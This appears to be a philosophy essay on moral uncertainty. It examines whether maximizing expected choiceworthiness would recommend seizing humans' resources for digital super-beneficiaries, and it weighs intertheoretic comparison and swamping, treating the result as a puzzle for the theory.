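# How vast welfare stakes override moral constraints under moral uncertainty

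## Constraints, moral uncertainty and the case of the seized resources

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. A person may know exactly what a policy would do to everyone it affects and still not know whether it is right, because she does not know which moral theory is true. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases. Under the best known, she weighs each theory by how probable she finds it and how much is at stake if it is true.

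The rule gives sensible advice in everyday cases but causes problems when a theory puts no limit on how much can be at stake. The main example is total utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximize the sum of welfare, including the welfare of new lives. If an act's possible gain in welfare is large enough, total utilitarianism can determine the choice even for someone who thinks the theory is almost certainly false and is nearly sure that the act is a mass killing.

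Some digital minds, conscious beings that would run on computer hardware, might turn energy and materials into welfare far more efficiently than people do. Total welfare would then be highest if they had the resources that people live on. Someone who is confident but not certain that humans have a right to keep those resources needs to know whether she is confident enough to rule out seizing them.

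### What a constraint forbids

A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) is Transplant. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs and a sixth, healthy patient whose organs could save them all. If the choice has no other effects, killing the healthy patient leaves four more people alive, so a theory on which only outcomes matter requires it. Those who think the surgeon must not do it usually appeal to a deontological constraint, a moral rule against a kind of act, such as killing, that holds even when the act would do more good or prevent more acts of the same kind.

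Someone could care about rights a great deal and still recognize no constraints, if she aimed only to minimize violations of them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) calls this view a "utilitarianism of rights". He points out that its followers would have to punish a man they knew to be innocent if that calmed a mob which would otherwise kill many others. A constraint forbids this, since it governs what the agent herself does, whatever other people will do as a result. Nozick believes in constraints because people are separate. A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now and benefits later, but the punished man gets nothing in return, because society is not a larger person who suffers in one part and gains in another.

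Critics find moral constraints paradoxical. If killings are so bad, it seems odd to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. Deontologists have answers, but none is generally accepted, and the dispute is one reason a thoughtful person might not be certain that constraints exist.

Constraints also differ in whether enough good can override them. No amount of good can override an absolute constraint. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which an absolutist takes literally. A threshold constraint gives way once enough good is at stake. It might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two others but permit it to save a thousand. Rawling, in *Deontology*, explains the difference by the strength of the reason not to kill an innocent person. Absolutists hold that this strength is infinite, while those who accept thresholds hold that it is finite, though greater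 than the badness of one more death would explain. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of which kind his side constraints were.

Thresholds have a well-known weakness: nobody has a convincing account of where they lie, or why the number should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. They also give odd results near the line. If one more endangered person would bring the total up to the threshold, it may seem permissible to pull a bystander into danger so that killing an innocent person becomes justified and saves everyone else, including the bystander. But a threshold constraint is easy to put into numbers. Suppose one may kill an innocent person only to save a thousand or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* suggests a natural model, which is to count a killing as a thousand times as bad as letting someone die.

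### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

Suppose a person has a 49% credence (degree of belief) that the members of some animal species matter morally. She can do something that would benefit a human very slightly but harm those animals massively. She thinks it more likely that the animals don't matter, and if they don't, she should go ahead. Yet this looks reckless, because she would be taking a 49% chance of committing an atrocity for the sake of a very slight benefit.

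Cases like this persuade many philosophers that moral doubt should affect choice, and that the size of a possible wrong matters as well as its probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, add an example in which the best choice is wrong according to every theory under consideration. A doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan is evenly divided between the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as human welfare. On the first view, splitting the drug is slightly worse than giving it all to the woman (49 against 50), and on the second it is slightly worse than giving it all to the chimpanzee (98 against 100). Susan can therefore be certain that splitting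 is slightly wrong, but it still seems to be what a careful person would do.

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold versions of the view that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about ordinary facts, not on her doubts about morality itself. Weatherson objects that a person who acts on such doubts must care about doing right as such, whatever that turns out to be, when she ought to care about the people her actions affect. If the three are right, a probably false moral theory can never override a true one, and neither the problem of vast stakes nor any other problem about moral uncertainty arises.

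MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both, since coming to see an act as wrong should motivate her not to do it. Their stronger reply is a case about eating chicken. Sophie is sure that she should not eat a person and unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what it takes to be a person. If only factual doubts counted, it could be very important for her to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which is hard to believe. The case puts the burden of proof on those who would treat the two kinds of doubt differently, though it does not prove that they always call for the same treatment.

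### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

If moral and factual doubt do call for the same treatment, there is an obvious candidate for the rule. The standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty has a person multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products and pick the option with the highest total. The moral version puts theories in the place of possible results. It needs a measure of how strongly each theory supports each option, and the usual term for this is choiceworthiness: the strength of moral reason to choose an option, according to a given theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is then

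EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C(T₁) is the person's credence in theory T₁, CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory, and the sum runs over every theory in which she has some credence. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, is the rule that one should choose the option for which this sum is highest. The sum makes sense only if a unit of choiceworthiness means the same on every theory, which many philosophers doubt.

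With Susan's numbers, giving all the drug to the woman scores 50, and so does giving it all to the chimpanzee (half of 0 plus half of 100). Splitting it scores 73.5 (half of 49 plus half of 98), so MEC recommends splitting, in agreement with the intuition.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates the rule with a case involving a moral constraint. A person can avoid trivial social awkwardness by telling a lie. Baker supposes, purely for illustration, that she has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, which forbids the lie, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, which favours it because it produces slightly more pleasure.

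| | Kantian ethics (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Truth-telling scores (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4. Lying scores (1/3 × −100) + (2/3 × 2) = −32. So she should tell the truth, even though she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she ought to lie.

The choice depends on how far apart the options are on each theory. The truth is better by 110 points on the Kantian view, and the lie is better by 1 on the utilitarian view. The lie is therefore the better choice only if she finds utilitarianism more than 110 times as probable as Kantian ethics, which requires a credence in Kantian ethics below 1 in 111, or about 0.9%. In this example MEC protects a constraint that she barely believes in, even though MEC is often thought of as a utilitarian's way of handling doubt.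 It protects the constraint only as long as more is at stake in the constraint than in the competing consideration.

### Super-beneficiaries

Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain enormously more from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to the monster, which Nozick considered an embarrassment for the theory. He also asked whether it would be all right to kill someone painlessly and immediately create another person who would be just as happy for the rest of the victim's natural life. Total utility would not fall, so a utilitarian who wants to forbid the killing needs some other reason.

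For a long time people could dismiss the utility monster as a fantasy, since it is hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human one. Derek Parfit observed that millions of additional lives could have the same effect, and these are easy to imagine. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that software could make minds both very numerous and superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The paper uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being with this efficiency, on the grounds that "monster" could offend such beings.

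Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which a digital mind might become a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more welfare from the same resources than a human does. Copying a program is fast and exact, so a digital population could grow in a fraction of a human lifetime as much as a human population would in centuries. Digital minds need no housing and catch no diseases. Engineers could also leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, or build minds capable of pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life for the same energy, before counting any difference in how good the life is. Several of the routes are speculative, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that only one needs to work. All nine assume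 that digital minds can have welfare.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that, under utilitarianism, if super-beneficiaries exist and everyone complies with the theory, people ought to give them all resources and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. Deontological theories often forbid this because it involves redistributing what belongs to others. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone unsure about the ethics of creating new lives might be pushed towards giving super-beneficiaries everything, even if she thinks this is unlikely to be the best use of the resources. They find it more plausible that she should set something aside for existing humans, but say the answer she reaches depends on how she handles her uncertainty.

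### The seizure case

A simple case with definite numbers can test that dependence. A million people hold resources that they need to live. A decision-maker can either take the resources and use them to create and run digital super-beneficiaries, in which case the million people die (Seize), or leave the resources with them (Respect). The decision-maker cannot split the resources. One unit of choiceworthiness is the moral importance of saving one human life.

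| | Welfare theory (credence 1%) | Rights theory (credence 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seize | +10¹² | −10⁹ |
| Respect | 0 | 0 |

The welfare theory is total utilitarianism. On this theory, the lives of the new minds are worth as much as saving a trillion people, after subtracting the loss of the million humans. The gain, which is assumed for the example rather than forecast, is about a million times the loss, far more than the factor of 120 in the energy example.

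The rights theory contains a threshold constraint against killing. Deontologists commonly distinguish killing from failing to save, as in the difference between holding a baby's head under water and walking past a baby lying face down in a puddle. In this case, the decision-maker takes away what people already have and need, so their deaths count as killings. The theory gives each killing the weight of 1,000 lives not saved, so a million killings total −10⁹. Some deontologists would refuse to add up wrongs to different people in this way, but the formula needs some such total. The zeros for Respect are a convention because, as in the lying example, only the gap between the options matters.

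We must also stipulate that the rights theory gives newly created lives no weight against the killings, so that only rescuing people who exist anyway could justify the killings. Seize creates a trillion lives at a million killings, which is a million lives for each killing and well past the threshold of one thousand. If the new minds' welfare counted towards that threshold, the rights theory would permit Seize, and there would be no disagreement left to study.

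The assumption has a respected precedent in the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Taken strictly, the slogan has consequences that most people reject, such as that there is no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The rights theory does not need to go that far, because its defender can agree that creating happy minds is good and deny only that one may kill people to do it. However, her argument does require that the minds not exist yet. If they already existed and would die without the resources, they would be potential victims too, and the threshold might become relevant again.

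A 99% credence is very high for any contested moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run that test on moral beliefs, but there is little reason to expect people to do better in ethics. The decision-maker in the seizure case is therefore about as sure as anyone could reasonably be that Seize is the unjustified killing of a million people, yet under MEC she should still choose it.

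## How large stakes outweigh a probable constraint

The calculation behind that verdict is short. Let p be the decision-maker's credence in the welfare theory, V the gain from Seize on that theory, and K the weight of the constraint against Seize on the rights theory. Her credence in the rights theory is then 1 − p. Respect scores zero on both theories and Seize scores pV − (1 − p)K, so MEC recommends Seize whenever

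pV > (1 − p)K

In the seizure case, the left side is 0.01 × 10¹² = 10¹⁰ and the right side is 0.99 × 10⁹ = 9.9 × 10⁸, so the case for Seize is about ten times as strong as the case against it.

### The break-even credence

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the credence in the welfare theory at which MEC is indifferent:

p* = K / (K + V)

Here that is 10⁹ / (10⁹ + 10¹²), or about 0.1%, so the decision-maker would have to be about 99.9% sure of the rights theory for MEC to recommend protecting the million people. If she kept her 1% doubt, MEC would recommend Respect if each killing weighed as much as 10,200 lives not saved, instead of 1,000. The recommendation therefore depends on a roughly tenfold difference in a weight that nobody knows how to set.

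The number of victims cancels out of the formula because K and V are both proportional to it, so the result depends on the gain per person killed. MEC would imply the same conclusion about killing one person whose resources could support a million happy digital lives.

For every credence p above zero in the welfare theory and every finite weight K on the constraint, MEC recommends Seize if the gain V is above K(1 − p)/p. The gain required depends on the credence, so no single gain is large enough to override the constraint at every credence. For any fixed V, there is a credence, p*, below which the constraint holds. Under MEC, someone who gives the welfare theory one chance in a million should leave the people alone in the seizure case, unless the gain were about a thousand times larger. Her confidence in the constraint therefore protects the victims only up to a certain size of gain, and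 she has no control over how large the gain will be. An infinite K would block the result for every finite V, but it has a drawback discussed later under absolute priority.

The same calculation also accounts for doubt about the facts. If the decision-maker thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the digital minds would have any welfare, the expected gain falls from 10¹² to 10¹¹. The left side is then 10⁹, which is slightly more than 9.9 × 10⁸, so MEC still recommends Seize.

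### Swamping, fanaticism and thresholds

The seizure case is an example of swamping, in which one theory settles a decision because its stakes are large, regardless of what more probable theories imply. People often confuse swamping with fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it follows any probability, however tiny, when the stakes attached to it are high enough. In the standard example, Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite benefit you name. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if you name a large enough benefit, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

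A 1% credence is far larger than the tiny probability in the mugger case. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that people sensibly insure their homes even when they think the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%. They also say that, given the state of the debate, an honest inquirer should probably give at least 1% credence to the family of views that includes the total view, which ranks outcomes by total welfare. A rule to ignore one-in-a-billion chances would resolve the mugger case but would not affect the seizure case. One argument leads by small steps from ordinary trade-offs to full fanaticism, but the seizure case does not depend on it.

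A threshold constraint can also stop applying without any moral uncertainty. If Seize would rescue two billion people who already exist, the rights theory would permit it, and someone certain of that theory would go ahead. Anyone who objects to this has to change her rights theory, because changing how she handles moral uncertainty would not help.

A little doubt about a rights theory hardly changes the threshold at which killing is justified if the theory already has one, but it can create a threshold if the theory has none. Suppose killing one person would save s people who already exist. The killing is worth s − 1,000 on the rights theory and s − 1 on the welfare theory. With 99% credence in the rights theory and 1% in the welfare theory, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) recommends the killing once s passes about 990, which is 1% below the rights theory's own threshold. Now suppose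 the benefit consists of new lives instead. The rights theory never permits killing for that benefit, but with the same credences MEC recommends it once the net gain exceeds 99,000 lives per victim.

### What happens as populations grow

Greaves and Ord show that swamping is common when choices involve large numbers of possible people. They study axiology, the ranking of outcomes as better or worse. Some rivals to the total view rank outcomes by average welfare, some give less weight to each additional life as the population grows, and others count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever one chooses. Greaves and Ord suppose that someone divides her credence among the total view and these rivals and ranks outcomes by their expected value, which amounts to applying MEC to outcomes.

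One case adds a single person, whose life is worth living but below average, to an existing population. On the total view this is an improvement of fixed size. On the average view it makes things worse, but one more person lowers the average less when the population is larger, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In another case, people alive now can make themselves slightly better off by accepting a small risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the total view's reason for refusing grows without limit, while the other views' reasons for accepting stay bounded. In both cases, the ratio of the total view's stakes to the other views' stakes goes to infinity. So for any positive credence in the total view, and any fixed way of comparing amounts of value across the views, there is a population size beyond which the total view's ranking prevails.

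Greaves and Ord use an example to test whether real populations are large enough. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century and lives of a hundred years, which makes 70 trillion future lives. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. This saves 700 million future lives in expectation, while the present generation loses welfare equivalent to 7 million lives. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only existing people, so a credence of a little over 1% in the total view is enough to favor the sacrifice. A similar calculation for settling other planets, with deliberately modest assumptions, gives a ratio of 100 million to one.

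V is large only if the digital minds' lives would be clearly good. The total view belongs to a family of critical-level views, on which adding a person makes the world better only if her welfare is above a certain level. On the total view, that level is zero. Greaves and Ord show that credence in several such views acts like credence in a single one with an averaged critical level. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α should rank outcomes as if she had 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. As populations grow, this averaged view increasingly determines the ranking. If a digital mind's life were only just worth living, and so fell below the averaged level, creating it would make things worse on that view, and the prospect of creating a vast number of such minds would be a strong reason for Respect.

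MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case involving only humans. Someone is unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism or a version that counts only people who already exist. Helping people alive now seems to have the same value under both theories, so it is natural to put them on the same scale there. But about 7 billion people are alive now (their figure), and the expected number of future people is at least in the tens of trillions. A typical mammal species lasts one to two million years, and even a one-in-ten chance that humans last that long implies 10 to 20 trillion more people. If a choice set everyone alive now against everyone still to come, the break-even credence in total utilitarianism would be below 0.1%, about the same as in the seizure case. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that for almost any decision that affects the long-term future, the best option under total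 utilitarianism also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, even for someone with very little credence in that theory.

Greaves and Ord's results are about outcomes, so a deontologist can accept them all and still believe in constraints. She can agree that a world with a trillion happy digital minds is better than a world with a million humans and still deny that anyone may kill to bring it about, just as she denies that the surgeon in Transplant may kill one patient to save five. Greaves and Ord allow that a person might use their ranking only within the limits set by constraints, and they leave open what to do when the constraints themselves are in doubt.

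Getting from their result to Seize requires several further assumptions. The decision-maker must be unsure whether the constraint exists, and MEC must be the right rule for that kind of doubt too. The constraint must have a finite weight that one can compare with amounts of welfare, and that weight must not grow with V. This last assumption is easy to grant, since the number of killings stays at a million however many minds the resources go on to support. Most of the dispute is about the other assumptions.

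### How large the gain could be

If the constraint has a weight of 1,000 per killing, a decision-maker with 1% credence in the welfare theory should choose Seize only if it produces a net gain of more than 99,000 lives per victim. Shulman and Bostrom's energy example alone gives a net gain of 119, since 120 digital lifetimes replace one human lifetime. At that gain, the break-even credence is 1,000/1,119, or 89%, so even a decision-maker who was 80% sure of the welfare theory should leave the people alone.

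This changes over time because the killing happens once, while land or a renewable source of energy supports minds for as long as it lasts. The table assumes that the humans, if left alone, would have replaced themselves in constant numbers, and it counts a lifetime as 80 years. The tenfold improvement in quality of life is only illustrative.

| Gain per person killed | Net gain in human lifetimes | Break-even credence in the welfare theory |
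|---|---|---|
| 120 to 1, for one lifetime | 119 | 89% |
| 120 to 1, for one lifetime, each digital life ten times as good | 1,199 | 45% |
| 120 to 1, for 100 lifetimes | 11,900 | 7.8% |
| 120 to 1, for a million years | about 1.5 million | 0.07% |

An advantage of 120 to 1 would therefore be enough to produce the gain of a million lives per victim in the seizure case, if it lasted as long as Greaves and Ord expect humanity to last. The gain does not require minds with superhuman pleasures. Total utilitarianism gives a decision-maker no reason to ignore everything after the first century, though she would get a very different answer if she did.

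The evidence for these routes is uneven. Copying is the least speculative, and it explains how a digital population could grow to fill whatever resources it had. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, objects that large numbers don't make digital minds efficient. If a trillion of them each used as many resources as a human, they would produce a great deal of welfare but give no reason to take resources from humans. This objection is right, and it matters because the break-even credence depends on the gain per victim. Copying saves the resources needed for upbringing, since a copied mind is mature at once, but most of the advantage has to come from low running costs or better lives. The commentary complains that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence on running costs beyond the expectation that hardware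 will get cheaper.

Shulman and Bostrom use evolution to argue that engineered minds could have better lives. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers could build minds without that imbalance. The commentary doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, because it is hard to say what would make the difference. Its author suspects that the best account gives all conscious minds the same maximum. A reader replied that the ratio of worst pain to best pleasure might vary between minds, in which case one could not match both ends of their scales, and the author agreed that this probably defeats the simple version of the idea. The question is still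 open, but a common maximum intensity would cast doubt only on the second row of the table.

Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human brains, so that one of them could live through thousands of years in a single calendar year. The energy a mind needs rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so at first a faster mind gets no more life from each unit of energy. But under the rights theory, we can set aside only the welfare of minds not yet created, and speed would let minds that already exist benefit from enormous resources.

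Someone could reasonably doubt most of these factual claims, but under MEC such doubt only reduces the expected gain proportionally. If the last row of the table had a one-in-ten chance of being right, and there were no gain otherwise, MEC would still recommend Seize at 1% credence in the welfare theory.

### Whether swamping is a mistake

Many people will conclude that something is wrong with either MEC or the scale that makes the welfare theory's stakes so large. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody reasons this way about physics, and that in ethics too, a hypothesis on which more is at stake should count for more. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would start a self-sustaining fusion reaction among nitrogen nuclei and ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, this possibility would have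 dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. It would have been absurd to decide, in response, that the destruction of the planet would be less bad if Teller was right. MacAskill and colleagues worry that maximizing an expectation can require acts with almost no chance of doing good, but they regard that as a problem for decision theory in general.

Moral theories differ from physical hypotheses. If total utilitarianism is false, it is presumably necessarily false, and there was never an objective chance of its being true. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the analogy still holds, because people can sensibly bet on necessary truths. Whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7 is not a matter of chance, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

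A more important difference is that Teller's hypothesis was a reason to hold back, whereas the welfare theory in the seizure case is a reason to kill. To make the cases match, suppose there is a 1% chance that the atmosphere will ignite unless someone kills a million people. With about eight billion lives at risk, the killings would save 80 million in expectation, or 80 for each victim. The rights theory requires a thousand for each victim, so if it handles risk by simple multiplication, it forbids the killings unless the chance of ignition is at least 12.5%. A rights theory can thus set a strict threshold for how likely a disaster must be before one may kill to prevent it. MEC enters the 1% chance that the welfare theory is true directly into its calculation, without applying that threshold.

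A defender of MEC can argue that this result is correct, since the decision-maker's doubts about the rights theory include doubts about its strictness. She can add that considering the stakes sometimes protects constraints, as in the lying case.

Greaves and Ord are more cautious about where the reasoning applies. They agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good should not determine anyone's choices. Their own cases seem different to them because the total view deserves a credence of perhaps 1% or more and its recommendations there go against only mild preferences. The seizure case shares the first feature, but it overrides a near-certain conviction that the act is mass murder. Someone can therefore accept their conclusions about extinction and space settlement and still reject Seize. Greaves and Ord also say that it would not be unreasonable to take even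 their milder results as refuting the expected-value approach, though that would leave a serious question about what should replace it.

MacAskill and colleagues have a general reply to objections of this kind, which they give when answering the complaint that MEC demands too much of people. They argue that whatever makes a verdict seem wrong should already have affected one's credences, so holding it against MEC as well counts it twice. In the seizure case, the 99% credence and the weight of 1,000 per killing already reflect the horror of killing a million people. The reply has some force, but it cannot rule out judging MEC by its verdicts. Much of the support for MEC comes from cases such as Susan's, where its verdict seems right, so verdicts that seem monstrous must also count as evidence against it.

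The analogy is weakest on scale. People who worried about Teller's hypothesis could agree on how bad the destruction of the planet would be, and were unsure only whether it would happen. The decision-maker in the seizure case may know exactly what will happen but is unsure how much it matters, and the two figures she has to compare, 10¹² and 10⁹, come from different theories. They share a unit only because the case assumes that saving one existing person matters equally on both theories. If a unit on the rights theory were worth eleven units on the welfare theory, MEC would recommend Respect.

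## Whether welfare and rights can be measured on one scale

The verdict in the seizure case depends on the exchange rate between the two theories. Let r be the number of units on the welfare theory that equal one unit on the rights theory. The original case sets r at 1. The weight of the objection to Seize grows in proportion to r, so MEC recommends Respect once r exceeds about 10.1.

Neither theory supplies r. How a theory ranks risky options can show how large its differences in choiceworthiness are relative to one another. Suppose a theory holds that saving one person for certain is as choiceworthy as a coin flip between saving two people and saving nobody. Then, on that theory, the step from one life saved to two is as large as the step from none to one. But such judgments fix only the ratios between a theory's differences, so multiplying all its numbers by eleven changes none of its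 rankings. If the rights theory's total for Seize is rescaled in this way from −10⁹ to −1.1 × 10¹⁰, the theory still forbids the same acts, but MEC switches from recommending Seize to recommending Respect.

### Fixing the rate where theories agree

Sometimes the rate looks obvious, as it does between total utilitarianism and the version that counts only existing people, which seem to agree about the value of helping people alive now. Common-ground accounts are attempts to turn this thought into a method. As MacAskill and colleagues report, the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested finding a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as the shared unit. Andrew Sepielli proposed a test for finding such pairs, which uses three options, A, B and C. If the ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C is the same on both theories,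 the gap between A and B is treated as equal on both.

MacAskill and colleagues show that this test contradicts itself. Their example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. In their version of prioritarianism, the value of a life is the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years, and a drug would give each of them nine more. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so by Sepielli's test, saving Annie is worth the same on each. The utilitarian gain is 25 − 16 = 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, which makes the exchange rate 9 to 1. If Annie and Betty have instead each lived 64 years, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. The rate is then about 17 to 1 (MacAskill and colleagues round the gain to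 0.5 and get 18 to 1). The test therefore gives two incompatible rates for the same two theories. Sepielli gave up the proposal because of this objection.

The seizure case has the same problem. The welfare theory and the rights theory agree that saving two people is twice as good as saving one, so a life saved can serve as the shared unit, which gives r = 1. They also agree that killing two people is twice as bad as killing one. If a killing is the shared unit instead, r falls to 1/1,000, because a killing counts as 1,000 units on the rights theory and only one life on the welfare theory. The case for Seize is then about 10,000 times as strong as the case against it. Either choice of unit favours the welfare theory, but using a killing favours it more.

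Christian Tarsney compares theories through the kinds of reasons they share. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, they should by default agree on how strong the reasons to promote beauty are. This too can produce contradictions. Suppose someone divides her credence among three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good had the same value on every theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that someone with these credences is irrational unless she has some further belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, since a sceptic about comparison denies that such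 a belief is necessary.

Common-ground accounts also have limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they work for theories with overlapping values but offer no obvious way to compare a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one. A utilitarian rescues a stranger to increase total welfare, while a Kantian might do so out of respect for a person. They may not share a reason whose strength could serve as a common unit for comparing the two theories.

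### Theories with all their stakes multiplied

MacAskill and colleagues prefer a universal-scale account, on which every moral theory places options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. They compare choiceworthiness to mass. Many philosophers think it makes sense to imagine a world just like ours except that every object has twice the mass, so all the ratios between masses stay the same. In the same way, two moral theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio while everything mattered twice as much on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues call that theory an amplified version of the other. On their account, for any theory and any positive number k, there is another theory with all its stakes multiplied by k.

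Their main example is Sophie, who used to think that her friends' and family's welfare mattered more than strangers' because of her relationships with them. She now thinks that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might have decided that relationships add no value, so her friends and family matter less than she thought, or that she stands in a morally important relationship to everyone, so strangers matter more than she thought. Both views rank all options identically, but they give different reasons for saving a life. It would also be appropriate to feel disappointed on learning that the first was true, and perhaps to feel a new sense of connection on learning that the second was.

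If amplified theories are possible, utilitarianism is a family of theories, and so is any rights theory with measurable stakes. The exchange rate depends on which theories in each family one finds credible. The table shows how much this matters in the seizure case.

| Versions compared | Case for Seize | Case against Seize | MEC recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory × 1,000, original rights theory | 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10⁸ | Seize |
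| Both original theories | 10¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁸ | Seize |
| Original welfare theory, rights theory × 100 | 10¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | Respect |

Amplifying the rights theory increases its weight against rival theories but does not make its constraint any stricter. The version multiplied by 100 still permits killing an innocent person to save a thousand, because the value of saving a life is also multiplied by 100. At 99% credence in that version, MEC again recommends Seize once the gain exceeds about ten million lives per victim.

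A decision-maker can divide her credence between versions of a theory. Suppose she gives 89% credence to the original rights theory, 10% to the version multiplied by 100, and 1% to the welfare theory. The case against Seize is then about 1.09 × 10¹⁰, just enough for MEC to recommend Respect. But she can divide her credence in the welfare theory too. If she moves a tenth of that 1%, a thousandth of her total credence, to a version multiplied by 100, the case for Seize rises to 1.09 × 10¹¹ and MEC recommends Seize again.

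The problem gets worse if she spreads her credence over ever larger values of k. If she halves her credence each time k doubles, every version adds the same amount to the expected stakes, and the total is infinite. If she does this for both theories, MEC has to subtract one infinity from another and gives no answer. To avoid this, her credence must fall quickly as the versions become more extreme, and she needs a reason for making it do so.

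### Reasons to believe one version over another

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how anyone could have evidence for one amplification over another when the two agree about every possible choice. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the ordinary methods of ethics apply, including intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. For example, they find it clearly implausible that an extra year of healthy life for someone in a rich country matters a million times as much if prioritarianism is true as if utilitarianism is true. They also think that people should change their beliefs as little as possible when they meet a new argument. So if Sophie accepted impartiality because it is simpler, she should mostly believe the version on which her friends matter less. If she accepted it because it seemed arbitrary which people she was close to, she should mostly believe the version on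 which strangers matter more.

This advice could lead the decision-maker in the seizure case in either direction. MacAskill and colleagues describe Ursula, who used to think that harmful acts were ten times as wrong as harmful omissions and now thinks they are equally wrong. Her new view could mean that killing is less bad than she thought, or that letting people die is as bad as she thought killing was. If the factor is 1,000 instead of ten, the second reading gives the amplified welfare theory in the first row of the table. The rights theory might be amplified instead. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel hold that having rights gives people a dignity they would otherwise lack. If so, a human life may matter more on the rights theory than on the welfare theory, even when the question is only whether to save it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a utilitarian could accept this kind of dignity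 too, by holding that people have a right to be saved as strong as their right not to be killed.

None of these arguments determines a value for r. Kamm and Nagel's point is a reason to set r above 1, but it doesn't show whether r should be 2 or 2,000. This matters because the verdict changes at 10.1.

One way to set r is to work backwards from the judgment that Seize is plainly wrong, which implies that r is above 10.1. One of Ross's suggestions would allow this, since it makes facts about how theories compare depend on facts about how an uncertain person should choose. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. In their example, Kate has 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to the very poor. It seems that she should give, but only because we already see how much more is at stake if Singer is right. The objection is fair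 about what makes a comparison true, but a judgment can be good evidence for something it does not explain. Someone who finds Seize monstrous even after allowing for her doubts has some reason to think that she had underrated the constraint. But if she raises r whenever she dislikes MEC's result, she learns nothing from MEC beyond what she had already decided.

### If the theories cannot be compared

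Sceptics think there is no fact about r. Edward Gracely, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty, called attempts to compare an act's importance under rival theories "ultimately meaningless and fruitless". The most general argument for this view starts from the arbitrary choice of unit. If a theory's stakes only represent how it ranks acts and gambles, nothing could make a unit on one theory larger or smaller than a unit on another.

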